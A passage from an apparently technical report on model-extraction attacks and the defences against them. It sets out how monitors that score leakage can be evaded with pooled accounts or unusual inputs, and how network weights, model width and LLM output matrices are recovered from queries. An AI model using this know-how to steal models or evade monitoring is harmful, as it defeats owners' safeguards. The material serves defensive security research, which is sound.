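For a validation set of 100 loan applications, half of them approved, H(S) is one bit. If the monitor's tree sorts them into two leaves of 50, each 90% pure, 0.47 bits of entropy remain, for a gain of 0.53. If the owner's tree makes two leaves that are 98% pure, its gain is 0.86, and the user's score is 0.53/0.86, or 62%. These bits measure information about the loan decisions, so two trees with entirely different splits can have the same gain.

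Kesarwani and colleagues tried a second score, which measures how much of the input space a user's queries have covered. They simulated ten users who each sent 1,000 queries designed to find every leaf. The highest score for one user was 28%, but three users who pooled their queries could reach 51%, and five could reach 69%. A group's score is less than the sum of its members' scores because their queries overlap. A monitor that scored each account separately would report at most 28% and so underestimate what a group had learned.

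Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, wanted a score that works for any type of model. They reasoned that whatever a model knows comes from its training data, so they estimate how much of the information in that data a user has extracted. For a new query and its reply, which together form a record u, the score is

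I(u) = PCC(D, u) × I(D) − PCC(Q, u) × I(Q).

D is the training data, Q is the set of records the user already has, PCC is a correlation coefficient and I(·) is an entropy. The first term adds to the user's score for resemblance to the training data. The second subtracts what the user had already learned, much as the chain rule for mutual information does. The monitor adds up the results and reports the total as a percentage of the information in the training data.

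This score doesn't track the weights either. One of Yan and colleagues' test models was a spam filter that used logistic regression on 46 features. It has 46 weights and one constant, so each exact probability it returns gives a linear equation in 47 unknowns. Forty-seven independent queries therefore determine the whole model, however much information the training data holds.

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, used a leakage score to set how much computation a user must do before receiving an answer. The score comes from differential privacy, a branch of mathematics that limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. The service trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. The score is low when nearly all the teachers agree, because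 the answer then depends little on any one part of the data, and higher when the vote is split.

Before reading the reply, the user's computer has to solve a puzzle, and each step up in difficulty doubles the expected work. The difficulty depends on how far the user's total privacy loss exceeds what an ordinary user would have accumulated with the same number of queries. For 10,000 queries to a digit classifier, an ordinary user's total time rose from 74 seconds to 84, while an attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated photographs needed nearly six hours. But privacy loss measures leakage about the training data, so a reply to an input on which the teachers all agreed would add very little to the total, even if it revealed something new about the weights.

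### Queriers who adapt to the score

The puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues attach to queries work best against attackers who lack suitable data. In their tests, an attacker with real digit images trained a copy that was 99.5% accurate using 8,000 queries, which took 67 seconds including the puzzles. On a set of small colour photographs, a similar attacker spent 163 seconds and reached 91.7%. The most effective attackers were also among those the puzzles delayed least. An outside safety evaluator would probably face harder puzzles, because safety tests deliberately use unusual prompts and the teachers would often disagree about them.

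Dziedzic and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence. Picking queries with low estimated leakage scores usually made the copied model worse, and even an attacker who knew the exact scores gained little, since ordinary inputs all scored about the same. They didn't test an attacker with many accounts. They argue that each account would still have to solve its own puzzles, but the work required rises exponentially with an account's excess leakage score, so ten accounts with a tenth of the excess each would do much less work in total than one account with all of it. Setting the work for each query separately would remove this advantage, but they leave that to future work.

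The other two monitors have both been tested against the same adaptive attacker, designed by Yan and colleagues. It sends a set of independent queries, repeats them to average out any noise in the replies, and adds repetitions until the averages are precise enough. For the spam filter, one set contains 47 queries.

| Repetitions | Queries (arithmetic) | Copy's agreement with the spam filter | Score of Yan and colleagues | Score of Kesarwani and colleagues |
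|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 799 | 69.9% | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| 36 | 1,692 | 89.9% | 82.4% | 60.0% |

If the owner had set an alarm at 60%, the older monitor's alarm would have gone off only when the copy agreed with the original on nine test emails out of ten. Part of the delay comes from using a decision tree to imitate a different type of model, which Kesarwani and colleagues had not tested. Neither score is as good as the comparison suggests, because a copy that labels emails by coin flip agrees with a spam filter half the time. Agreement of 69.9% therefore doesn't mean that the attacker has extracted 69.9% of the information in the filter.

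Yan and colleagues' own score has a weakness that their attacker didn't exploit. The score rises when inputs resemble the training data, but the equations can be solved with any independent inputs. An attacker could choose inputs that look nothing like real emails, which should keep the score low without making the equations harder to solve. Their full defence adds more noise to the replies as the score rises, so this attacker would also get less noise.

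Unlike a leakage ceiling, the three offline scores have a related weakness in how they handle adaptive attackers, who learn from one query to the next. Kaneko and Baldwin's bounds allow for such attackers if I(Z;T) is the highest value any prompt can reach, but their measurements cover only the prompts that their chosen attacks found. Marich is itself an adaptive attack, but its score depends on the attacker's copy, which the developer can't see. Duddu and Rao's network records only whether someone carried out an attack, so it can't represent an adaptive attacker.

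| Method | What it takes in | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Baldwin | Replies and labels for whether the attack succeeded | Bits per query about the success of an attack |
| Karmakar and Basu | Labels from the original and predictions from the copy | Shared information between the two models' predictions |
| Duddu and Rao | Types of attack and the attributes they reveal | Bits about a three-level rating of the attacker's knowledge |
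| Kesarwani and colleagues | A user's queries and replies, and a validation set | Information gain about validation labels, as a percentage of the owner's tree |
| Yan and colleagues | A user's queries and replies, and the training data | Estimated percentage of the training data's information |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | Votes of models trained on parts of the training data | Privacy cost to the training data |

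## Query counts from the extraction of small networks

Papers on extracting small networks usually report how many weights the attack recovered, how precisely, and from how many queries. Together, these figures give a demonstrated rate in bits per query.

The simplest target is a logistic regression, like the spam filter that 47 queries were enough to copy. It multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a probability:

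p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))).

Anyone who sees p can undo the last step, because log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each reply therefore gives a linear equation in w and β, so d + 1 independent queries are enough. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on six datasets and extracted every one this way, using 41 queries on average and at most 113. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth.

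If the recovered weights were about as accurate as the probabilities, each query yielded roughly 30 bits. Amazon's prediction service returned probabilities with 16 significant digits at the time, and a probability of that length holds at most 53 bits. The attack would therefore have extracted more than half of the maximum.

A published query count is an upper limit on the number an attacker needs, and a better method may need far fewer. For example, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a five-class model with 530 unknowns using 530 queries, each of which returned five probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two such probabilities is linear in the weights, so 106 independent, precise replies should be enough.

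A hidden layer makes the equations harder to solve. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues fitted a copy to the replies by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. Gradient descent can end at the wrong weights, and Tramèr and colleagues report agreement between the two models rather than errors in the weights.

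### How a ReLU network reveals its neurons

More precise methods take advantage of a common activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Apart from its ReLUs, a simple ReLU network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is piecewise linear, like a sheet of paper folded into flat pieces. The creases are where a neuron's sum passes through zero and the neuron switches on or off.

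Suppose a network with two inputs contains the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and multiplies its result by 4 before adding it to the output. The neuron contributes nothing on one side of its crease and 8x₁ − 12x₂ + 4 on the other, so crossing the crease changes the output's slope by 8 in the x₁ direction and by −12 in the x₂ direction. The other neurons don't switch at that point, so their slopes cancel when the attacker subtracts the output's slope on one side from its slope on the other. The ratio 8 : −12 equals 2 : −3, the ratio of the neuron's weights, and the position of the crease then gives the constant.

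The attacker can't determine the outgoing weight of 4 separately from the incoming weights and constant, because doubling those and halving the outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. The attacker also has to work out which side of the crease the neuron is active on, because the change in slope alone doesn't show this.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov based a complete attack on this idea in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). An attacker can find a crease by picking an input on either side of it and repeatedly halving the distance between them, which gives about one more bit of its position per step. But if only one neuron switches between the two inputs, the output along the line between them consists of two straight segments, so the attacker can measure the height and slope of each and calculate where they meet. After recovering the first layer, the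 attacker can compute its outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first. Errors in early layers carry over into later ones, so the attack needs precise weights throughout.

The attack makes strong assumptions. The attacker knows the architecture, can send any real numbers as input, and receives the raw output of a network that computes with 64-bit numbers.

### Bits per query from one output number

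Multiplying the bits recovered per weight by the number of weights, and dividing by the number of queries, gives

demonstrated rate ≈ parameters × log₂(initial range / remaining error) ÷ queries.

The initial range is the largest possible error when guessing a weight without queries. If all weights lie between −1 and 1 and the guess is always zero, the initial range is 1. For the remaining error, Carlini and colleagues report the largest difference between any true weight and its extracted value, after allowing for symmetries. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. The first column lists the number of inputs, the width of each hidden layer and the number of outputs.

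| Network | Parameters | Queries | Bits per weight | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 36.0 | 0.12 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 37.0 | 0.11 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 27.1 | 0.13 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 39.7 | 0.43 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 30.2 | 1.3 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2.97 million | 29.4 | 1.0 |

For the largest network, 100,480 parameters at 29.4 bits each come to 2.95 million bits, or almost exactly one bit per query. The result doesn't depend much on the initial range. A network with 784 inputs often has weights nearer 0.04 than 1, and starting from that range lowers the rate to about 0.8. The precision a thief needs matters more. If eight bits per weight were enough, as may be true of some language models, the useful rate would be 0.27 bits per query.

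Each reply was a single 64-bit number, so the attack recovered about a 64th of the leakage ceiling. An attack that used every bit would have needed only 46,000 queries. Much of the difference comes from replies that only help to locate a crease, and some of those creases belong to neurons that the attacker has already recovered. Measuring a slope also wastes bits, because the attacker subtracts two nearly equal outputs and their leading digits cancel.

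The demonstrated rate also changes as attacks improve. On the same 784-128-1 network, the best earlier method used 1.2 million queries and left errors of up to 0.29, which works out to about 0.15 bits per query. The new attack raised the rate more than sixfold, while the ceiling stayed at 64 bits. A developer who had based a query limit on the older rate would have needed to lower it when the new paper came out.

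### Replies that contain only a label

A service can also return only the most likely class. Each query then reveals at most one bit if there are two classes and 3.3 bits if there are ten. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues wrote that returning only the label would easily break their attack.

Labels alone were already enough to extract simpler models. Tramèr and colleagues found that extracting their logistic regressions from labels took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. The total number of bits was similar, since 2,050 labels could hold 2,050 bits and 41 probabilities with 16 digits each could hold about 2,200. An attacker can get close to a full bit from each label by searching for inputs where the label changes, with each reply halving the search interval.

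Deep networks are harder to extract from labels. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it meets a neuron's crease. An attacker can find these bends and use them to work out the neuron's weights. At Eurocrypt 2025, a team that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir claimed to do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, instead of exponentially.

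This claim assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron in a reasonable number of queries, an assumption that Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) challenged in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* A search will almost never find a bend for a neuron that is active on all but one in a billion inputs. In trained networks with 20 layers, Ito and colleagues found neurons whose chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. The rate at which the search found a neuron's bends was proportional to the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states, which is 2p(1 − p) for a neuron that is active with probability p.

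Neurons that are always off don't hinder the attack, because they contribute nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one such neuron, collecting more bends reduced the error in the next layer's extracted weights only up to a point. They solved this by recovering the neuron's combined effect from bends in the next layer. The copy's weights may differ from the original's, but its outputs are the same as long as the neuron never switches. Queries almost never reveal the missing bits, and a thief has almost no use for them, so they are nearly equivalent to a symmetry.

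The Eurocrypt team later demonstrated a complete extraction, but on an artificial, untrained network whose weights made the problem easier. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The networks classified small images into ten classes and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The parameter totals and rates below are calculated from their results for handwritten digits.

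| Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per bit recovered | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 24,000 | 98.5% |
| 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 450,000 | 99.9% |

The queries-per-bit figures are based on 16.7 bits per weight, because the largest reported error in a hidden neuron's weights was 9.34 millionths of the length of its weight vector. The figure for six hidden layers is slightly too low, since the attack skipped three neurons that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The agreement figures come from tests on random noise rather than images of digits.

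With four hidden layers, the demonstrated rate is about 0.00004 bits per query, against a ceiling of 3.3. At the ceiling rate, extraction would have taken 68,000 queries, but the attack took about 78,000 times as many. Nearly all of these queries went into collecting bends, at roughly 265,000 per bend. Each bend presumably takes so many because there are 784 inputs, and the attacker has to measure the boundary's direction along each one on both sides of the bend. The attack on the larger network used 20 times as many bends, which accounts for its higher total.

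Even the smaller extraction would take about 170 years at one query a second. A limit on queries would prevent it, at least with this method.

However, the method's main improvement required no new queries. To decide on which side of a crease each neuron is active, the Eurocrypt team had sent more queries along the label boundary, while Ito and colleagues used the bends they had already collected. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, their method got 506 of 510 neurons right, while the older one got 337 right from the same bends. A better analysis can therefore extract more information from old replies, which a developer can't take back.

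### Several outputs, unknown architectures and smooth activations

Most classifiers compute a score for every class, but this doesn't necessarily multiply the leakage by the number of classes. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) studied what the extra scores add. When one neuron switches, the slope of every output changes in the same direction, and only the size of the change differs. In the earlier example, the output gave the neuron a weight of 4, and its slope changed by 8 and −12. A second output that gave the neuron a weight of 1 would change its slope by 2 and −3.

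In general, the changes form a table

Δ = c rᵀ,

where r holds the neuron's incoming weights and c holds its effect on each output. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, the table has 7,840 entries, but 793 numbers determine all of them. The rest of the table repeats the same information.

Abad and colleagues combine the ten copies into one estimate of the neuron's weights, which reduces the numerical error from imprecise replies without more queries. They tested this with 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and found improvements, especially at 32 bits. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the extra outputs also reveal the relative sizes of its outgoing weights. So a reply ten times larger leaks more, but probably much less than ten times as much.

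Developers also can't rely on keeping a network's architecture secret. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use raw outputs to recover the network's depth and the width of each layer along with the weights. They guess a layer's width, then check it by running part of the extraction. If the true width is 20 and the guess is 23, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, one for each extra neuron. They report complete extractions of a range of ReLU networks. Keeping the architecture secret hides few bits anyway, because the widths of 20 layers, each below 1,024, take only 200 bits to write down.

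Smooth activation functions are a bigger obstacle to these methods because they have no creases. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues said that ReLU was the only assumption fundamental to their attack, and that the best models all used ReLU or similar functions. Large language models have since moved away from ReLU, and Llama 3 uses a smooth function. Smoothness doesn't hide the weights in principle, because every reply still gives an equation in them. An attacker can try to solve these equations by fitting a copy of the network to the replies, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Asselineau and colleagues presented work on extracting networks with smooth activations at the CRYPTO conference in 2026.

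### From 100,000 weights to 70 billion

The largest network whose weights were fully recovered in these papers is still the 784-128-1 network from 2020. Llama 3.1 70B has about 700,000 times as many weights. At the same rate of about 30 queries per weight, extracting it would take about 2 trillion queries, or 66,000 years at one query per second.

This extrapolation probably makes the attack look too easy in some ways. The 2020 attack changes its inputs by tiny amounts, while a user of a language model can only swap one token for another. The example model also has 80 layers, compared with one to three in the networks the 2020 attack extracted. Its attention multiplies activations by each other, so its output isn't linear even between creases. It computes with 16-bit numbers, which makes small changes in slope hard to measure.

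An attacker extracting a small network sees only the final output, and has to search for points where its slope changes abruptly to learn anything about what happens inside. Researchers with internal access may receive the values between layers directly, or 128,256 logits instead of one score, so the query counts from small networks don't apply to them.

An attacker may not need to recover every weight. Tramèr and colleagues also copied a face classifier with 412,160 unknowns using only 41,216 equations. That is too few to determine the weights, but the copy's probabilities were still within about a thousandth of the original's. The classifier had no hidden layers, so this result is weak evidence about deep networks, but it shows that counting recovered weights can underestimate how well a copy works.

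### Rounding

Rounding a model's outputs reduces the information in each reply. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities from their multi-class models and repeated the extraction. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack that used only labels.

A probability with four decimal places has 10,001 possible values, or 13.3 bits. Compared with the 53 bits of a 16-digit probability, this removes three-quarters of the ceiling without any visible benefit to the developer. (The test measured how often the copy chose the same label, so the rounding may have made the extracted weights less precise without changing that result.)

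Rounding was a more effective defense for some decision trees. The attack used exact confidence values to tell leaves apart, and rounding made different leaves look alike. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on several trees.

Rounding outputs to two decimals should also disrupt the 2020 attack on ReLU networks, which compares outputs at inputs very close together. The rounded outputs would usually be identical. Moving the inputs further apart makes the difference visible but risks crossing another crease. However, rounding also creates new boundaries, where a gradual change in the input makes the rounded output jump, for example from 0.73 to 0.74. An attacker can locate the exact point of the jump as precisely as the inputs allow.

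Returning only a label is an extreme form of rounding, and Ito and colleagues (2026) showed that small trained networks can be extracted even from labels alone. Rounded scores usually reveal the label too, except when the top two scores round to the same value. Rounding can therefore increase the number of queries extraction needs, but only to roughly the number needed by an attack that uses only labels.

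Smaller replies do not necessarily leak proportionally less. Suppose a service holds a single secret weight w between 0 and 1. If it returns w times the input with 53 bits of precision, one query reveals w and further queries add nothing. If it returns only whether w is above a threshold that the user chooses, each reply carries one bit, but 20 replies locate w to within a millionth. The maximum number of bits per query is 53 times lower, but someone with enough queries can learn almost as much about w.

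The published results differ widely in how much the smaller replies helped.

| Change to the reply | Fall in the ceiling | Effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-class model: 16 digits to four decimal places | 4-fold | None visible |
| Logistic regression: probability to label | 53-fold | About 50 times as many queries |
| ReLU network: 64-bit number to one of ten labels | 19-fold | About 23,000 times fewer bits per query |

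The last row compares different networks, and the one that returned labels was deeper, so the labels account for only part of the drop. For logistic regression, the number of queries rose almost in proportion to the fall in the ceiling.

The first row is the most worrying for a leakage budget. A developer might round its model's probabilities to four decimals, calculate that each reply can now carry only a quarter as many bits, and allow four times as many queries. The ceiling on total bits would stay the same, but the attacker would get four times as many queries, and the attack needs no more queries than it did before the rounding.

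## What logit queries reveal

A language model gets its logits by multiplying the vector x from its last layer by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wx.

The vector x has h numbers, where h is the model's width, and z has l numbers, one per token. In the example model, all 128,256 logits come from only 8,192 numbers, so fixed rules connect the logits. The weights in W determine these rules, and anyone who collects enough full logit vectors can work them out.

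### Rules that connect the logits

A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens might have an output matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt whose final vector is (3, 1) would then produce the logits 3, 1, 4 and 5, and one whose final vector is (1, 2) would produce 1, 2, 3 and 0.

A researcher who sees only the logits knows the third must be a fixed combination of the first two, z₃ = az₁ + bz₂. The two replies give her 3a + b = 4 and a + 2b = 3, so a and b are both 1. She finds z₄ = 2z₁ − z₂ in the same way. If the logits for a third prompt begin with 2 and 2, she can predict that the others are 4 and 2, so she learns nothing new about the matrix from the third reply.

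She has learned four numbers, two for each rule, although the matrix has eight entries. In general, h independent replies determine h numbers for each of l − h rules. In the example model, that is 8,192 × 120,064, or about 984 million numbers, equal in count to 1.4% of the model's weights. At 16 bits each, they hold 15.7 billion bits, so the first 8,192 logit vectors can reveal an average of 1.92 million bits each about the output matrix, or 94% of the leakage ceiling of 2.05 million bits per reply.

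Every logit vector lies in an h-dimensional subspace of an l-dimensional space, much as every point on a tabletop lies in one plane of a room. A researcher who doesn't know the model's width, h, can find it by collecting logit vectors until new ones stop adding dimensions. Log-probabilities also work if she subtracts the average from each set, which removes the unknown constant.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the 8,193rd vector can be predicted only approximately. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors spreads in each independent direction. These values drop sharply beyond the number of dimensions the model uses. The location of the drop gave the width to within one dimension for five of the six open models tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which uses fewer dimensions than it has.

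The older LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its rules contain 195 million numbers. The method recovered 8.6 bits per number in tests on this model. Assuming it used slightly more than 8,192 vectors, that is about 205,000 bits per query. A reply of 32,000 16-bit numbers can carry at most 512,000 bits, so the method recovered about 40% of the maximum. By comparison, the best attack on a small ReLU network got about one bit per query.

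### What remains unknown about the output matrix

The rules determine the output matrix only up to an h × h transformation. If G is any invertible h × h matrix, then

Wx = (WG)(G⁻¹x),

so the matrix WG with final vectors G⁻¹x gives exactly the same logits as W with x. In the toy model, one could double the first column of W and halve the first number in every final vector. G has 67 million entries in the example model, which is the difference between the 1.05 billion entries of W and the 984 million numbers that the rules fix.

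This ambiguity arises only when the researcher doesn't know the final vectors. Suppose a company takes a public model and retrains only its output matrix. The researcher can run the public part to compute the final vector x for any prompt, and each logit then gives a linear equation in one row of W. About 8,192 prompts determine all 1.05 billion entries without ambiguity. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, lists earlier work that recovered private classification layers in this way.

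For a wholly secret model, part of the ambiguity comes from an exact symmetry. The example model rescales each vector to a standard length before using it in a layer or the output matrix. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every layer's weights to match produces the same replies. Carlini and colleagues proved that this symmetry makes it impossible to recover W exactly from logits in all the common designs. Specifying the rotation takes about 33.6 million numbers, or 537 million bits at 16 bits each, which is far more than the 31 million bits in the order of the neurons but only 0.05% of the bits in the stored weights.

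Logits do contain information about the other half of the h × h ambiguity, also about 33.6 million numbers, which is not a symmetry. The rescaling puts all the final vectors on a sphere. The output matrix W stretches this sphere into an 8,192-dimensional ellipsoid, whose shape shows how W stretches space.

Each new logit vector is another point on the ellipse, so it gives only one more equation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) count h(h + 3)/2 unknowns for a model of width h. When h is 2, that is five, the number of points needed to determine an ellipse in a plane. They calculate that determining the ellipse of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would take about 33.6 million vectors.

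| Logit vectors from the example model | Numbers about the output matrix they fix | Most bits per vector about that matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The first 8,192 | 984 million | 1.92 million |
| From there to about 33.6 million | 33.6 million | about 16 |
| Any after that | 0 | 0 |

The bit counts in the table are calculated at 16 bits per number. Extrapolating the rate from the first thousand queries to a million would overestimate the total leakage about this matrix by a factor of more than 100.

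Nobody has carried out the ellipse stage on a large model. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. They extrapolate from timings at widths up to 256 on 64 processors that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they say this figure is only for intuition. Collecting the vectors through a commercial service would also have cost about $16.5 million at the September 2025 price of GPT-4 Turbo. Free access to full logits would remove this cost, but collecting the vectors at one query a second would still take more than a year.

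The fall in the rate applies to one version of a model. If the developer retrains the output matrix, the subspace changes and queries can reveal new information. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model with published copies from many points in its training. A single full output lay in the subspace of the copy that produced it, but not in those of the copies saved just before and after. An update that leaves the output matrix alone does not change the subspace.

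### A lower ceiling for later replies

Logit vectors after the first 8,192 still carry information about the other 69.5 billion weights, because those weights produce the final hidden vector. But someone who already knows the output matrix can learn only that hidden vector from each reply. If the software stores it as 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, the reply can add at most 131,072 bits, a sixteenth of its apparent ceiling.

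By the chain rule, N replies can therefore reveal no more than

16.8 billion + 131,072 × N bits

about the example model, where 16.8 billion is the number of stored bits in the output matrix. To hold all 1.13 trillion bits, the replies would have to number at least 8.5 million, not 550,000.

For the script that sends 576,000 prompts in 20 working days, the ceiling falls from slightly more than the whole model to 92 billion bits. That is about 8% of the stored weights, or 16% of an 8-bit copy, so the developer can rule out complete extraction from those replies, whatever method an attacker uses. This assumes each prompt returns one logit vector, rather than one per token.

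### Extraction from OpenAI's models in 2024

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full logit vectors. Several returned log-probabilities for the five or so most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using a certain word. A large enough bias brings any token into the top five, and subtracting the known bias then gives that token's logit relative to a reference token. The reference token takes one of the five places, so each reply can reveal four new logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full vector takes about 25,000 queries.

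With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width each time.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
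| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack extracted the output matrix only from ada and babbage, using under 20 million and under 40 million queries respectively. The errors were 0.0005 and 0.0007 after allowing for the h × h transformation. By the same conversion as for LLaMA 65B, the attack recovered about five bits per number. If both models used GPT-3's 50,257-token vocabulary, it recovered at least 13 bits per query from ada and 12 from babbage. These rates are calculated, like the 205,000 bits for LLaMA 65B. Returning five log-probabilities instead of a full vector lowered the rate more than 10,000-fold, but the attack was still cheap.

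The same replies also revealed one more bit about the architecture, which was which of two common normalization methods ada and babbage used. One of them, LayerNorm, removes a dimension from the final vectors and then adds a constant vector back. Subtracting the average reply removes that constant, so the number of dimensions falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues knew the exact width but withheld it at OpenAI's request. A width takes only a dozen or so bits to write down, but it can be very valuable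 to a competitor.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. This made the attack more expensive, but it was still possible as long as users could set a bias and see which token came first.

### Bits per query about one prompt's logits

Carlini and colleagues measured how precisely, in bits, six methods recover the logits for a prompt, and how many queries each method needs per logit. Dividing the bits of precision by the queries per logit gives bits per query.

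| What a reply contains | Method | Bits of precision per logit | Queries per logit | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Four logits and a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 | 92 |
| Top five log-probabilities | Five logits, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Top log-probability | Slight bias on one token | 6.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Top token only | Repeated halving | 7.2 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
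| Top token only | Many tokens, midpoint biases | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Top token only | Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

These are bits about the logits for one prompt, so they don't belong in a leakage budget as bits about weights. The method that gets 92 bits per query about logits got about 13 bits per query about ada's weights. Once an attacker knows the output matrix, further logits, even at 92 bits per query, reveal nothing more about it apart from the slow gains from the ellipse.

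Recovering five logits per reply should beat recovering four, but the method is numerically unstable, so the attacker has to send extra queries.

### A ceiling that the best method nearly reaches

When a reply is a single token, its ceiling of log₂ l bits shows how far any method could improve. Suppose each logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width B, and the attacker wants it to within ε. That takes log₂(B/ε) bits per logit, so recovering all l logits takes at least

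l × log₂(B/ε) / log₂ l

queries. OpenAI's service allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens at a time, which leaves about 300 possible answers and lowers the ceiling from 17 bits to 8.2. For a range of 100 and 18 bits of precision, an attacker needs 24.6 bits per logit, and therefore at least 3.0 queries. The best method used 3.7. Carlini and colleagues describe it as within a factor of two of the optimum, and at this precision it is closer than that.

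Extraction methods rarely come this close to their ceiling. The attack on ReLU networks reached 1/64 of its ceiling, and label-only extraction reached about 1/100,000. Here the attacker measures one number per token, and the service lets her raise or lower each number by any amount. She can therefore choose biases that make all 300 or so answers about equally likely, which maximizes the entropy of a reply. Midpoint biases made some tokens come up far more often than others, and balancing them raised the rate from 2.9 to 4.9 bits per query (last two rows of the table). Someone attacking a ReLU network has no such control over the neurons and uses most of her queries to search for them.

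The bound assumes that logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues call this its main unrealistic assumption and suggest that most logits probably cluster around a typical value. Their results support this. Their ten rounds of halving could yield at most ten bits, but narrowing a range of 100 to 7.2 bits of precision would take nearly 14, so the real range was probably smaller.

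Clustering lowers the minimum number of queries only modestly. If logits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, for example, an attacker would have 3.6 fewer bits to learn about each one. The minimum would fall from 3.0 queries per logit to 2.6, and the best method would still be well within a factor of two of it.

The assumption of independence matters much more, because the output matrix creates linear relationships among the logits. Once an attacker knows these relationships, she needs only 8,192 logits for each new prompt to calculate the other 120,064. In the example model, the bound for independent logits is about 383,000 queries per prompt, but the method with balanced biases could get the 8,192 logits it needs in about 30,000.

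Finlayson and colleagues (2024) describe this shortcut, which reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from 20,000 to 800 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo with log-probabilities available. They add that someone could work out the subspace once and share it with any number of users. The count behind the bound is correct, but a developer who used it as a safety margin would have been wrong by a factor of 13 for any attacker who already had the subspace.

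### Noise and lower precision

Adding random noise to the logits makes the subspace harder to recover. Carlini and colleagues added noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage, and found that more noise caused larger errors in the extracted matrix. Enough noise would prevent the attack, but it would also make the logits less useful to everyone else, including an evaluator who wants to measure the probability of a rare answer.

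The noise stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated, so an attacker could not average it out by repeating the prompt. But different prompts have different noise and share one output matrix, so collecting more prompts than the minimum should still reduce the error.

Carlini and colleagues found that reducing the precision of LLaMA 7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 did not hide the model's width, which they recovered with the same number of queries each time. This may have been a weak test, because developers generally leave the output matrix at full precision when they compress a model (Finlayson and colleagues, 2025).

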